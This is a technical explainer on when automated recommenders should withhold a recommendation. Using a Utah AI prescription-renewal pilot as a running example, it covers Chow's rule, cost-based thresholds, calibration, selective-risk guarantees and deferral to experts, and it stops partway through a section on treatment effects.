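# When an automated recommender should abstain, and what abstaining costs

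## What it means for a system to withhold a recommendation

An automated recommender is software that proposes an action or an answer to someone who may follow it, such as a shop's product suggestions or a chatbot's answer to a medical question. Most recommenders produce an output for every case they receive, even when the evidence is weak. Some can instead give no recommendation and leave the case to someone or something else. Computer scientists usually call this abstention or the reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, dates its study to 1970. Abstaining prevents some bad recommendations, but it also discards some good ones and moves work and risk to whatever handles the case afterwards.

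In January 2026, for example, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles patients' requests to renew a medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that the system may renew what a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. For each request, the system either recommends the renewal or escalates the request to a physician.

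TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the first five months of results. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as a need for new lab work. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the remaining 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

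These numbers are uncertain because the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. They are also hard to reconcile with later figures that the public radio station KUER published and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports. Of 2,317 requests from January through September, the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter, though "completed" may mean something narrower than "recommended". The 72% is adequate for illustrating vocabulary, but it is weak evidence of how well the system works.

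In the Utah example, the *recommendation* is "renew". An *abstention* is a case that the system receives but makes no recommendation on, so each escalation is an abstention. The *fallback* is whatever happens to the case next. Here, a physician takes over. Abstention is called *deferral* when the fallback is a named person or expert. *Coverage* is the share of cases received on which the system makes a recommendation, 72% here, and the *abstention rate* is the remaining 28%.

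Two error rates matter and are easily confused. *Selective risk* is the average loss, or the error rate, among the cases on which the system recommends. In Utah it was 9%, if every renewal that a physician would not yet approve counts as an error. That is a strict definition, since a physician who asks for a lab result has not necessarily found harm. The *bad-action rate* divides the same errors by all the cases received, including abstentions. In Utah that was 9% of the 72% of cases on which the system recommended, or about 6.5% of all cases.

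Coverage has other meanings elsewhere. In conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible answers with a statistical guarantee, it is the probability that the set contains the correct answer. In retail, it often describes the catalogue. *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012) defines it as the share of catalogue items that the system actually recommends, and *A Comprehensive Review on Non-Neural Networks Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Systems* (2021) defines it as the share of items for which the system can make a prediction. A shop that recommends the same ten bestsellers from a large catalogue to every visitor has very low coverage by the 2012 definition, even though every visitor gets a recommendation.

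### Abstaining and advising against

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024), a philosophical study of systems that can abstain, treats an abstention as a response outside the set of defined answers to a question. For the question "Is this person creditworthy?", the defined answers are yes and no, so a system that responds "no" has not abstained. Likewise, a system that tells a patient "do not renew this medicine" has made a recommendation, which can be wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues express the same distinction as a function that returns either the model's prediction for the case or a special symbol that stands for no prediction.

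The distinction between abstaining and rejecting affects how errors are counted. Suppose a lender's software turns down every applicant whose case is unclear. If the lender records those refusals as abstentions, the error count leaves out the creditworthy applicants who were turned down.

The line is harder to see when the fallback is to show nothing. *A Lightweight Method for Modeling Confidence in Recommendations with Learned Beta Distributions* (2023) describes a simulation in which a recommender may pick only a limited number of users, suggests one item to each, and sends nothing to the rest. The simulation is modeled on phone notifications, where each message is a small interruption. Shops have a similar reason to withhold recommendations. According to *Recommendation Systems for Tourism Based on Social Networks* (2019), a confidence score can help a site decide which recommendations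 not to display, since an erratic one can lose the user's trust.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026), a company preprint on ranked recommendations, lists a plain popularity ranking and manual review among the safe defaults when a recommender abstains. It also notes that research on deferral usually models how good the human expert is, whereas in many ranking systems another automatic rule handles the case. Either way, the user experiences the recommender and its fallback together, so a poor fallback can undo the benefit of a well-chosen abstention.

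### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

Hendrickx and colleagues sort the reasons for abstaining into ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when its outcome stays uncertain even with ample data. Schuster's example is a program that labels tumours benign or malignant from measurements of the cell nuclei. The measurements of benign and malignant tumours partly overlap, and a new tumour in the overlap could be either. Measuring ten thousand more tumours the same way would only map the overlap more precisely, though a different measurement might resolve it. The Utah escalations for new lab work look like this kind of ambiguity, since the missing fact can be obtained at some cost.

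Hendrickx and colleagues add a less obvious source of ambiguity, a model too simple for its task. If the true boundary between the classes is curved and the model can only draw straight lines, it will keep making mistakes along the curve no matter how much data it is trained on.

A novel case has few or no similar cases in the past data. Schuster imagines a classifier that has learned a handful of dog breeds and then receives a photograph of a cat, so every answer it can give is wrong. A milder example is a photograph of a dog in the snow when all the training photographs were taken in summer. The right answer is available, but the system has little basis for choosing it. Broken sensors and deliberate attempts to fool the model also produce novel inputs. More data of the right kind does help here, so a log of these abstentions is useful to whoever maintains the system.

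A system can detect an unfamiliar case just by comparing its inputs with those of past cases. Detecting an ambiguous case also requires the outcomes of those past cases, and often the trained model's output for the new one.

Drift fits this division poorly. Doku distinguishes missing data, as with a new customer who has no history, from missing context, as when a customer's tastes have changed since the records were made. A user who rated a thousand films ten years ago but now likes different ones still looks familiar by any count of ratings. A check for unfamiliar inputs will not flag this user, and a confidence score based on the old ratings may not either.

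### Where the check can sit

A system that can abstain must both make predictions and decide whether to output them. Hendrickx and colleagues call the parts that do this the predictor and the rejector, and designers can connect them in three ways.

The rejector can come before the predictor and act as a filter, so that the predictor never runs on a case too unlike the training data. This design is simple, works with any predictor and saves computation. But the rejector has no information about the predictor's mistakes, so in practice designers use this design almost entirely to detect novel cases.

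The decision to abstain can also come after the prediction. The predictor computes an answer, a score estimates how trustworthy that answer is, and the system releases the answer only if the score reaches a set value, the *threshold*. Designers can add this check to an existing model without retraining it, and it can catch ambiguity. How well the check works depends on the score, but according to Hendrickx and colleagues, the score often need not be an accurate probability, as long as it ranks the cases in the right order.

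Designers can also train the predictor and the rejector together, so that "abstain" becomes one more output beside the ordinary answers. In one method, which Schuster describes, they hand-label some training examples, such as blurred photographs, as "abstain". Joint training lets the predictor and the rejector adapt to each other, but it requires a purpose-built algorithm. Changing how often the system abstains can mean retraining it from scratch.

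The position of the check also affects what an evaluator can learn later. If the check runs after the predictor, the evaluator can count how many of the suppressed answers were right. With a check before the predictor, there are no suppressed answers to assess unless the evaluator runs the predictor on the rejected inputs anyway.

Medical researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted in Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public materials on the Utah pilot to show that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. This matters more as the pilot proceeds because, under its design, physicians eventually stop reviewing each renewal and the system's own escalation rules determine when a clinician gets involved.

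### Support and confidence

A threshold is usually applied to support or confidence. Both terms have specific meanings in association rules, a technique for finding patterns in records such as shop receipts. Suppose a shop has 10,000 receipts. Onions and potatoes appear together on 400 of them, and 340 of those 400 also list burger meat. The *support* of the rule "onions and potatoes, therefore burger meat" is the share of all receipts that list all three items (340 in 10,000, or 3.4%). Its *confidence* is the share of onion-and-potato receipts that also list burger meat (340 in 400, or 85%).

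Suppose saffron and oat milk appear together on only three receipts, and all three also list dark chocolate. The rule that saffron and oat milk predict dark chocolate then has a confidence of 100%. A recommender that ranks rules by confidence alone will put this rule first, even though it is based on three receipts.

The Wilson interval, a standard way of putting a range around a proportion, shows how little three shoppers prove. For an observed success rate p in n cases, its lower end is

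(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When every case is a success the formula shrinks to n/(n + z²), so three out of three gives 3/6.84, or about 0.44. For 340 out of 400 the lower bound is about 0.81. The perfect record is compatible with a rule that fails more often than it works, and the imperfect one is not. A perfect record would need 17 successes in a row to overtake 340 out of 400 on this measure. Even 0.44 is too kind if the shop found the rule by searching through thousands of combinations, since some of those will go three for three by luck. The calculation also assumes that the next customer resembles the past ones.

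The lower bound alone doesn't distinguish a rule that has barely been tested from one that is often wrong. A rule that is right 200 times in 400 has a lower bound of about 0.45, practically the same as a rule that is right three times in three. The three-for-three rule may be excellent, and a few dozen more cases would show whether it is. The 200-in-400 rule is right half the time, and 400 more cases will most likely confirm that. A system that also stores support (the number of cases) and confidence (the share the rule got right) can report why it abstained, because low support points to an unfamiliar case, and low confidence with plenty of support points to an ambiguous one.

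Outside association rules, these terms are used more loosely. Support becomes the amount of past data that bears on this kind of case and this action, usually a count or a share. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way for children on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The method groups similar patient states and counts how often clinicians took each action, such as raising the oxygen flow, in each group. If the count falls below a threshold (the paper tries 5, 10 and 15), the method keeps the clinicians' own frequency of choosing that action instead of trying to improve on it. A higher threshold leaves more of the decisions to existing practice.

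The count is for each combination of patient state and action. A group may have hundreds of hours of records but almost no instances of the action in question, and the records cannot show what an action would have done if nobody took it.

Confidence in the wider sense is the system's score for how likely its recommendation is to be right or to help. It might be the probability a classifier assigns to its answer, or how closely several models agree. Unlike a count of receipts, this score can be much higher or lower than the actual likelihood.

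### A thousand cases

Suppose a recommender receives 1,000 cases. If it recommends an action for every case, 800 of its recommendations are good and 200 are bad. If its designers add a threshold that makes it abstain on 300 cases, 665 of the remaining 700 recommendations are good and 35 are bad.

| | Recommends on all | Abstains on 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Good actions recommended | 800 | 665 |
| Bad actions recommended | 200 | 35 |
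| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Selective risk | 20% | 5% |
| Bad-action rate | 20% | 3.5% |

The threshold lowers selective risk from 20% to 5% by withholding 300 recommendations. Of these, 165 would have been bad and 135 (45%) would have been good.

By comparison, a system that chose its 300 abstentions at random would keep, on average, 560 good actions and 140 bad ones. Its selective risk would stay at 20%, because random abstention removes good and bad actions in the same proportion, but its bad-action rate would fall to 14% because it recommends less. A falling bad-action rate therefore does not prove that a threshold picks out the right cases. Selective risk does not measure how many cases a system answers, so a system could reach 5% by answering 700 cases or by answering 20.

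These figures don't include what happens to the 300 cases after the system abstains. If a physician takes them over and chooses well, many of the 135 good actions still happen, though later and using the physician's time. If the fallback is to do nothing, none of them happen. The 165 bad actions are avoided only if the fallback does not repeat them. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on these results and on how bad each kind of mistake is, which a cost rule has to state in numbers.

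## Theory: when a prediction is too uncertain to use

The standard rule for turning costs into a threshold comes from work on machines that read printed characters. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) put separate weights on a correct reading, a wrong reading and a refusal to read, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected cost. He returned to the subject in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), and computer scientists now call the result Chow's rule.

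In the simplest version, a correct prediction costs nothing, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs d. Let p be the probability of the most likely class. If the system predicts that class, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so predicting costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining costs d every time. Predicting is at least as cheap as abstaining when 1 − p ≤ d, which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 − d

If an abstention costs a fifth as much as an error, the system should predict only when the probability p that its prediction is correct is at least 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same numbers to point out that the system doesn't need an exact value of p. It should predict whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

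With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a system should never abstain if the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error. With ten classes, the top probability can fall to 0.1, so abstaining can make sense even when its penalty is up to 0.9 times the penalty for an error.

The rule also limits how often a system should abstain. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derive the limit from the fact that an answer to any case below a threshold t would be wrong with a probability of more than 1 − t. Suppose a system errs on 5% of cases when it answers all of them. At a threshold of 0.80, each abstention avoids at least 0.2 expected errors, so the system can abstain on at most 0.05/0.2, or 25%, of its cases. If it abstains on 40%, its probability estimates are too low.

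Chow's 1970 paper also relates the error rate to the abstention rate, both measured as shares of all cases. His error rate is therefore what the first section called the bad-action rate. Suppose a system abstains on 40% of cases when it tolerates a 10% chance of error, and on 30% when it tolerates 12%. The extra 10% of cases it answers each have a 10% to 12% chance of error, so they add 1.0 to 1.2 errors per hundred cases received. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same relation as a curve of errors against abstentions, whose slope at any point equals the tolerated chance of error. If the probabilities are accurate, an engineer can therefore work out the error rate from how the abstention rate changes with the tolerated chance of error, without knowing any correct answers.

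### Benefit, harm and the fallback

Chow's simplest costs suit a character reader. A recommender also produces benefits, and its fallback may do something useful with the case. Let B be the benefit of a good recommendation, H the harm of a bad one and V the value of the fallback, all in the same units and measured against doing nothing. If a recommendation helps with probability p, making it is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average, and abstaining is worth V. Recommending is better when

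p > (H + V)/(B + H)

The same threshold follows from a general form of Chow's rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the largest chance of error worth taking as a ratio. The top is the cost of an abstention minus the cost of a correct answer, and the bottom is the cost of an error minus the cost of a correct answer. A benefit is a negative cost, so here an abstention costs −V, a correct answer −B and an error H, which makes the ratio (B − V)/(B + H). One minus this ratio is the threshold above.

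Suppose a bad recommendation does four times as much harm as a good one does good, so B = 1 and H = 4.

| What happens after an abstention | V | Recommend only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, at no cost | 0 | 0.80 |
| A physician decides, usually well | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| The patient waits and gets nothing | −0.3 | 0.74 |

The fallback value of 0.2 could come from a physician who is right 90% of the time. Her decisions are worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 per case, and subtracting 0.3 for her time and the delay leaves 0.2. A better fallback raises the confidence required for a recommendation. If the fallback is worth more than B, the threshold rises above 1 and the system should never recommend anything.

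V can also differ from case to case. A physician's time costs more at three in the morning, and not every patient can wait. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) therefore writes the cost of abstaining as c(x), a function of the case x, so each case has its own threshold. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) extends the rule to any measure of loss, so that the system abstains when the prediction's expected loss is at least the cost of abstaining. The rule can then account for the size of a mistake, such as how far a predicted drug dose is from the correct one.

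### The break-even point for a thousand cases

In the first section's example, a threshold withheld 300 of 1,000 recommendations, of which 165 would have been bad and 135 good. Abstaining on those cases changes the total value by

165H − 135B + 300V

If the fallback does neither good nor harm, V is zero, and abstaining is worthwhile only if H/B exceeds 135/165, or about 0.82. In medicine the ratio easily exceeds that, but in a shop it often doesn't. If the harm from a poor suggestion is a twentieth of the benefit from a good one, the threshold prevents about 8 units of harm but loses 135 units of benefit, even though it cuts selective risk from 20% to 5%.

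For other fallbacks, the break-even value of H/B is (135 − 300V/B)/165. The physician worth 0.2B lowers it to about 0.45, and the wait that loses 0.3B raises it to about 1.36. If the fallback is worth more than 0.45B per case, its total benefit exceeds that of the 135 good recommendations, so abstaining is better even if bad recommendations do no harm.

With B = 1 and H = 4, recommending on every case is worth 800 − 800 = 0. Using the threshold raises this to 665 − 140 = 525 with the worthless fallback, 585 with the physician and 435 with the wait. Abstaining on 300 random cases with the worthless fallback is worth 560 − 560 = 0, so the whole gain of 525 comes from choosing the right cases to withhold.

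A threshold can pass the break-even test and still be too strict, because the test uses only the average over all withheld cases. Suppose the recommendation had a 65% chance of being good in 100 of the 300 withheld cases and a 35% chance in the other 200, which makes 65 + 70 = 135 good ones, as before. If harm and benefit are equal and the fallback is worthless, withholding all 300 gains 165 − 135, or 30. But under the rule, the system should recommend whenever p exceeds 0.5, which includes the first 100 cases. Withholding only the other 200 gains 130 − 70, or 60.

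### When nobody can state the costs

Many organisations cannot or will not say how many delayed prescriptions are as bad as one wrong prescription. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) study two ways of posing the problem without that number. In the bounded-improvement form, the designer sets the highest acceptable selective risk and looks for the rule with the most coverage. In the bounded-abstention form, the designer sets the lowest acceptable coverage and looks for the rule with the least selective risk. They called this second form "bounded-coverage" in their 2021 preprint, and Chow (1957) had already considered a similar problem, minimising error at a given rejection rate.

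Franc and colleagues prove that both forms lead to the same strategy as the cost-based rule. The system makes its best prediction for each case and answers only if the expected loss is below a cut-off. It may have to choose at random whether to answer cases exactly at the cut-off.

Getting the most coverage within a limit on selective risk can require choosing some cases at random. Suppose a system receives 600 easy cases with a 2% chance of error and 400 hard ones with a 20% chance, and the permitted selective risk is 5%. Answering only the easy cases gives a selective risk of 2%, so the system can answer more. Answering everything gives 92 expected errors in 1,000 cases, or 9.2%, which is above the limit. The most coverage comes from answering the 600 easy cases and 120 of the hard ones, because 12 + 24 expected errors in 720 cases is exactly 5%. Nothing distinguishes those 120 from the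 other 280, so the system has to pick them at random. A hospital would probably prefer to answer none of the hard cases and accept lower coverage.

The example also shows that a risk limit implicitly sets how bad an abstention is relative to an error. A system that answers only some of the hard cases is behaving as if an abstention were exactly 0.2 times as bad as an error, since only at that ratio are answering and abstaining equally good for those cases under Chow's rule. A manager who asks for a 5% limit has chosen that ratio without knowing it. A 1% limit would make the system abstain on every case, since even the easy cases fail 2% of the time.

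The 5% limit also applies to the average error rate, not to each case. The 120 patients with hard cases who receive a recommendation face a 20% chance of error, and the system meets the limit only because the easy cases lower the average.

### When the probabilities are wrong

This theory assumes that the system has the true probabilities, but real systems have only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when those estimates are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on classifying remote-sensing images.

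Suppose that when a classifier reports 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time for disease A but only 65% of the time for disease B. A single threshold of 0.80 then accepts predictions of B that are much too risky. A higher threshold for B fixes this without discarding good predictions of A.

A score is *calibrated* if its values match how often the system is right, so that 80% of the predictions scored at 0.8 are correct. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) found a problem like the one with disease B in models that score how well a caption fits an image (*Leveraging Data to Say No*). On a set of videos of human actions, the scores for correct labels varied widely within some classes and little within others. The same score therefore meant different things for different classes, which makes a single cut-off unreliable. To correct for this, they compare the score of the proposed caption with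 the scores of similar but wrong captions for the same image.

How much calibration matters depends on how the designer sets the threshold. If the designer derives it from stated costs, the threshold is a probability, and scores that are ten points too high will make the system recommend in cases where it should abstain. If the designer sets it to reach a required coverage (the share of cases that must get a recommendation), only the ranking of the cases matters.

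### Noise and lack of knowledge

Statisticians call the noise in ambiguous cases *aleatoric* uncertainty and the lack of knowledge about novel ones *epistemic* uncertainty. Chow's rule abstains when the total uncertainty is high. Franc and Paplham (2025) propose a rule in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* that abstains only when the epistemic part is high.

Their rule uses *regret*, which is the expected loss of the system's prediction minus the expected loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. The system abstains when the expected regret exceeds a fixed penalty, δ. When the outcome is a coin toss, the ideal predictor does no better than the system, so the regret is zero and the system answers.

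Suppose a system has to predict which of two drugs, A or B, will work better for a patient. Thousands of similar patients are on record, and A worked better for 55% of them. The system recommends A and has a 45% chance of being wrong. The ideal predictor would also recommend A and be wrong just as often, so the system's regret is zero.

A second patient has a rare condition with no useful records. Two theories of it are equally plausible. If the first theory is true, A works better for 95% of such patients, and if the second is true, for only 15%. The average is again 55%, so the system recommends A with a 45% chance of being wrong. The ideal predictor would know which theory is true. It would choose A under the first and be wrong 5% of the time, or B under the second and be wrong 15% of the time, for an average of 10%. The regret is 45% − 10%, or 35 percentage points.

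Chow's rule with a permitted error of 30% abstains for both patients, while the regret rule with a limit of 10 points abstains only for the second. But if one theory has an 80% chance of being true and puts A at 95%, and the other puts A at 5%, the system's chance of error is 23% and its regret is 18 points. Chow's rule then recommends A because the error is within its limit, while the regret rule abstains because the regret is above its limit.

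Under the regret rule, uncertainty about a probability is harmless when it doesn't change the best choice. If one theory gives A a probability of 70% and the other gives it 90%, A is the right choice under both, so the regret is zero even though the true probability is unknown.

Franc and Paplham illustrate the difference with a line fitted to ten noisy points. Most of the training inputs lie near zero, where the noise has a variance of 2.66. With an abstention cost of 2, the rule based on total uncertainty abstains at zero despite the nearby data. The uncertainty about the line's height there is much smaller, very roughly a tenth of the noise, so the regret rule with a limit of 1 makes a prediction.

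They also tested the rules on data simulated from random cubic curves, with 3,000 trials at each of several training-set sizes. The regret rule had the lowest regret at every size. With little training data, the rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of that uncertainty came from ignorance. The test is weak because it scored the rules on regret, which the regret rule minimises, and generated the data from the same kind of model that the rules assumed.

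Results on real data, judged by errors, point the other way. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) studied models that identify a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments it breaks into. They compared measures for deciding which identifications to trust. A measure scores 0 if it ranks every error last and 1 if it does no better than chance, so lower is better. For exact identification with their main model, total uncertainty scored 0.347 and the epistemic part alone scored 0.438. The top candidate's probability, which takes far less computation, scored 0.366.

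These results are consistent, because a wrong prediction counts as an error even when the outcome is as random as a coin toss. The choice of rule depends largely on the fallback. If the fallback is an expert who knows the true probabilities and charges a fee of δ per case, the regret rule is exactly right, because it consults her only when her knowledge is worth the fee. Sending her a coin toss would waste her time, since she can't predict it either. If the fallback is a safe default action, the reason for the uncertainty doesn't matter, so total uncertainty is the right measure.

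### Setting a threshold from limited data

Designers usually choose a threshold by testing the system on cases with known answers. In the thousand-case example, the threshold with 35 errors among 700 answers has an observed selective risk of 5%. The true rate could be higher, and probably is if the designers tried many thresholds and kept the one that looked best.

El-Yaniv and Wiener set out the framework for this problem in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). They describe a system by its risk-coverage curve, which shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. They show that if some rule in a known family is always right, a system can avoid all errors by answering only when every rule in that family that fits the training data gives the same answer. Few real problems are free of noise, so later methods allow a small risk and try to guarantee that it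 stays below a chosen limit.

The best-known of these methods is from Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which calls it selection with guaranteed risk. Jürgens and colleagues apply it to their molecules and set out the steps:

1. Set aside n cases with known answers that the model did not train on, and sort them by confidence.
2. Choose r, the highest acceptable selective risk, and δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails.
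3. Try a threshold in the middle of the sorted list. Count the cases it accepts, m, and the errors among them, k.
4. Compute an upper limit b on the true selective risk, as explained below.
5. If b is below r, try a looser threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise try a stricter one.
6. Repeat until the range is used up, which takes at most s = log₂ n tries, rounded up. Keep the loosest threshold that passed.

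The limit b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors in m cases would be a very unlikely piece of luck. It solves

Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ/s, summed from j = 0 to k

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. The δ on the right is divided by s because every threshold tried is another chance to be fooled by luck.

If the thousand cases in the example are the ones set aside, the search needs at most ten tries. To keep the overall chance of failure to 5%, each try is allowed a 0.5% chance. The threshold with 35 errors in 700 cases then has an upper limit of about 7.5% on its error rate, so the designers can promise that rate but not the 5% they observed. With ten times as many cases and the same proportions, the limit falls to about 5.7%. With only 100 accepted cases, even zero errors would support a promise of only about 5.2%.

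The procedure cannot make up for a weak model. The main model of Jürgens and colleagues ranked the right molecule first for only 13% of spectra, so guaranteeing a low risk of error meant withholding nearly every prediction. The model did better when it only had to include the right molecule in a list of 20 candidates, succeeding 48% of the time. The procedure could then answer up to 87% of cases with a permitted risk of 50%, slightly below the 52% risk of answering every case.

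The threshold was set on half of the test data and checked on the other half, and the observed risk stayed below the limit at every setting tested. Both halves came from the same benchmark, so the check doesn't show whether the limit would hold in a laboratory with different instruments. The benchmark also always includes the right molecule among the candidates, but a real database may not contain it.

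### Conformal methods

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) offers a simpler calculation with a weaker guarantee. It extends conformal prediction from sets of answers to other kinds of loss, as long as the loss has an upper limit and never increases as the threshold rises. The bad-action rate qualifies because raising the threshold can remove bad recommendations but never add them.

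The designer picks the loosest threshold for which

(bad actions among the n known cases + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the permitted bad-action rate. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next recommendation is wrong. With 35 bad actions in 1,000 cases the left side is 36/1,001, so the threshold in the example meets a limit of 3.6%.

This guarantee holds on average. If many hospitals each collected 1,000 cases and set their thresholds this way, the bad-action rate across all of them would be at most α, but some hospitals would exceed it. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure gives a stronger guarantee, that any one hospital has at most a δ chance of exceeding its limit.

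The simpler calculation doesn't work for selective risk, because selective risk can rise as the threshold rises. If a stricter threshold removes only correct answers, the same errors remain among fewer answers. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles such measures by testing, for each threshold, the hypothesis that it is unsafe. The designer accepts a threshold only if the data would be very surprising under that hypothesis. A correction for multiple tests keeps the chance of accepting any unsafe threshold below δ. The designer can then use the accepted threshold with the most coverage.

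One such correction is to fix the order of the tests in advance, start with a strict threshold and loosen it until a test fails. Each test can then use all of δ. In the example, the limit for the threshold with 35 errors in 700 cases falls from 7.5% to about 6.6%, provided every stricter threshold on the list has passed. The first threshold should not be too strict, because one that accepts a dozen cases will fail for lack of data and end the search.

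All three methods need *exchangeable* data, which means that swapping known cases with new ones would not change any of the probabilities. The next case is then equally likely to be any member of the combined group, so the known cases provide evidence about it. A hospital violates this condition if it sets its threshold on summer patients and uses it in the flu season, as does a company that changes its product after calibrating. The formulas will still return a number, but users can't tell from the number that it no longer applies.

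Even with exchangeable data, these guarantees apply to the whole stream of cases, not to each individual. The 5% limit, for example, left some patients with a 20% chance of error. A designer can calibrate separately for each group of patients, but each group then has less data. At the 0.5% level used above, seeing no errors in 50 patients guarantees only that the error rate is below about 10%.

The known cases must also include the right answers for cases where the system will withhold its own answer. This is possible for molecules and photographs, but medical records usually show only what happened after the treatment the patient received.

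### What holds selective systems back

A guarantee makes a threshold reliable, but it doesn't improve the underlying score. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a system falls short of a perfect ordering, which puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. In the thousand-case example, a perfect ordering would place all 200 bad recommendations among the 300 withheld. Random abstention would let through 140 of them. The actual threshold lets through 35, so at this coverage it achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over random abstention.

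They trace the shortfall to five sources: noise in the outcomes, a model too limited for the task, a score that ranks cases badly, too little data, and a remainder that includes changes in the data after training. Some of the shortfall can't be removed, because when an outcome is random, no score can identify in advance which predictions will be correct.

Their most practical finding is that the common calibration methods don't change which cases a system answers when it answers a fixed share, such as its best 70%. These methods stretch or squeeze all scores in the same way, which leaves the cases in the same order. Better selection needs a score that uses other information about the case and changes the order. This fits with the work of Fumera and colleagues, whose separate thresholds helped because they treated two cases with the same score differently.

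Jürgens and colleagues show how much the choice of uncertainty score can matter. Their model predicts a molecule's chemical features from its spectrum, then looks for the candidate that fits them best. Uncertainty about the features was almost useless for predicting whether the final answer was right, with values above 0.9 on the scale where 1 is chance. A model can be sure of the features and still pick the wrong molecule if several candidates share them.

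Measures of how far a spectrum lay from the training data did no better, at about 0.98 for exact identification, so abstaining on unfamiliar cases may not reduce errors. This result may not hold everywhere. No molecule in the test set had appeared in training, so all the cases were unfamiliar to some degree, which may have made the distance measures less informative.

### Learning when to abstain or defer

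Designers can also train a model to decide which predictions to release. *SelectiveNet: A Deep Neural Network with an Integrated Reject Option* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) describes a network with one output for the prediction and another for whether to release it. Training lowers the error on released cases and adds a penalty if coverage falls below a target, since the network could otherwise reach a low error by releasing almost nothing. A third output predicts every training case so that the network keeps learning from the hard ones.

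The approach did well on image benchmarks, but the learned selection may not be the reason. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (Feng et al., 2023) found that SelectiveNet and similar methods did better because their classifiers were better. Selecting by the classifier's own confidence worked better than using the learned selection output.

None of these methods considers how good the fallback is on a particular case. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), train a model to hand cases to an expert who also makes mistakes. They add "defer" to the list of classes and reward the model for choosing it on training cases that the expert got right. They prove that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best possible division of cases between the two. If the only goal is to minimize errors, that means deferring whenever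 the expert is more likely to be right than the model.

The cost-benefit rule gives the same answer and shows what happens when her time isn't free. If the expert is right with probability q and consulting her costs t, the fallback is worth qB − (1 − q)H − t. Putting that in for V gives a threshold of

p > q − t/(B + H)

With B = 1, H = 4, t = 0.3 and a physician who is right 90% of the time, the system should recommend when p exceeds 0.84 (the physician's row in the table above). If the same physician is right only 70% of the time on a rare condition, the threshold for those cases drops to 0.64. At p = 0.7, the system should therefore make the recommendation itself in a rare case but hand an ordinary case to the physician. A single fixed threshold would treat both cases the same way.

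The method needs the expert's own answers on the training cases, which many organisations never recorded. It also assumes that she will keep performing as she did on those cases. If deferral sends her twice as many cases, or only the hardest ones, her accuracy may change, but the model will keep deferring based on her old answers.

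## Theory: when past data cannot support an action

The methods in the last section need past cases with known answers, which treatment records rarely provide. If a patient took drug A and recovered, nobody knows whether she would have recovered on drug B.

Statisticians describe this problem with *potential outcomes*. Each patient has one outcome that would follow treatment, Y(1), and one that would follow no treatment (or a rival treatment), Y(0). The record contains only one of them, and the missing one is the *counterfactual*. The *treatment effect* for patients with characteristics x is the average difference between the two:

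τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

Researchers can estimate this average by comparing treated and untreated patients if two conditions hold. *Unconfoundedness* means that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment was unrelated to their potential outcomes. It fails if doctors gave the drug to patients who looked stronger in ways they didn't record. The *propensity*, e(x), is the probability that a patient with characteristics x received the treatment. *Overlap* means that e(x) is above 0 and below 1 for every x, so each kind of patient appears in both groups. *Strict overlap* requires e(x) to stay between κ and 1 − κ for some fixed κ above zero.

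Suppose a hospital has these records for two drugs:

| Age group | Drug | Patients | Recovered | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | A | 500 | 300 (60%) | 56–64% |
| Under 70 | B | 500 | 350 (70%) | 66–74% |
| 70 and over | A | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 57–63% |
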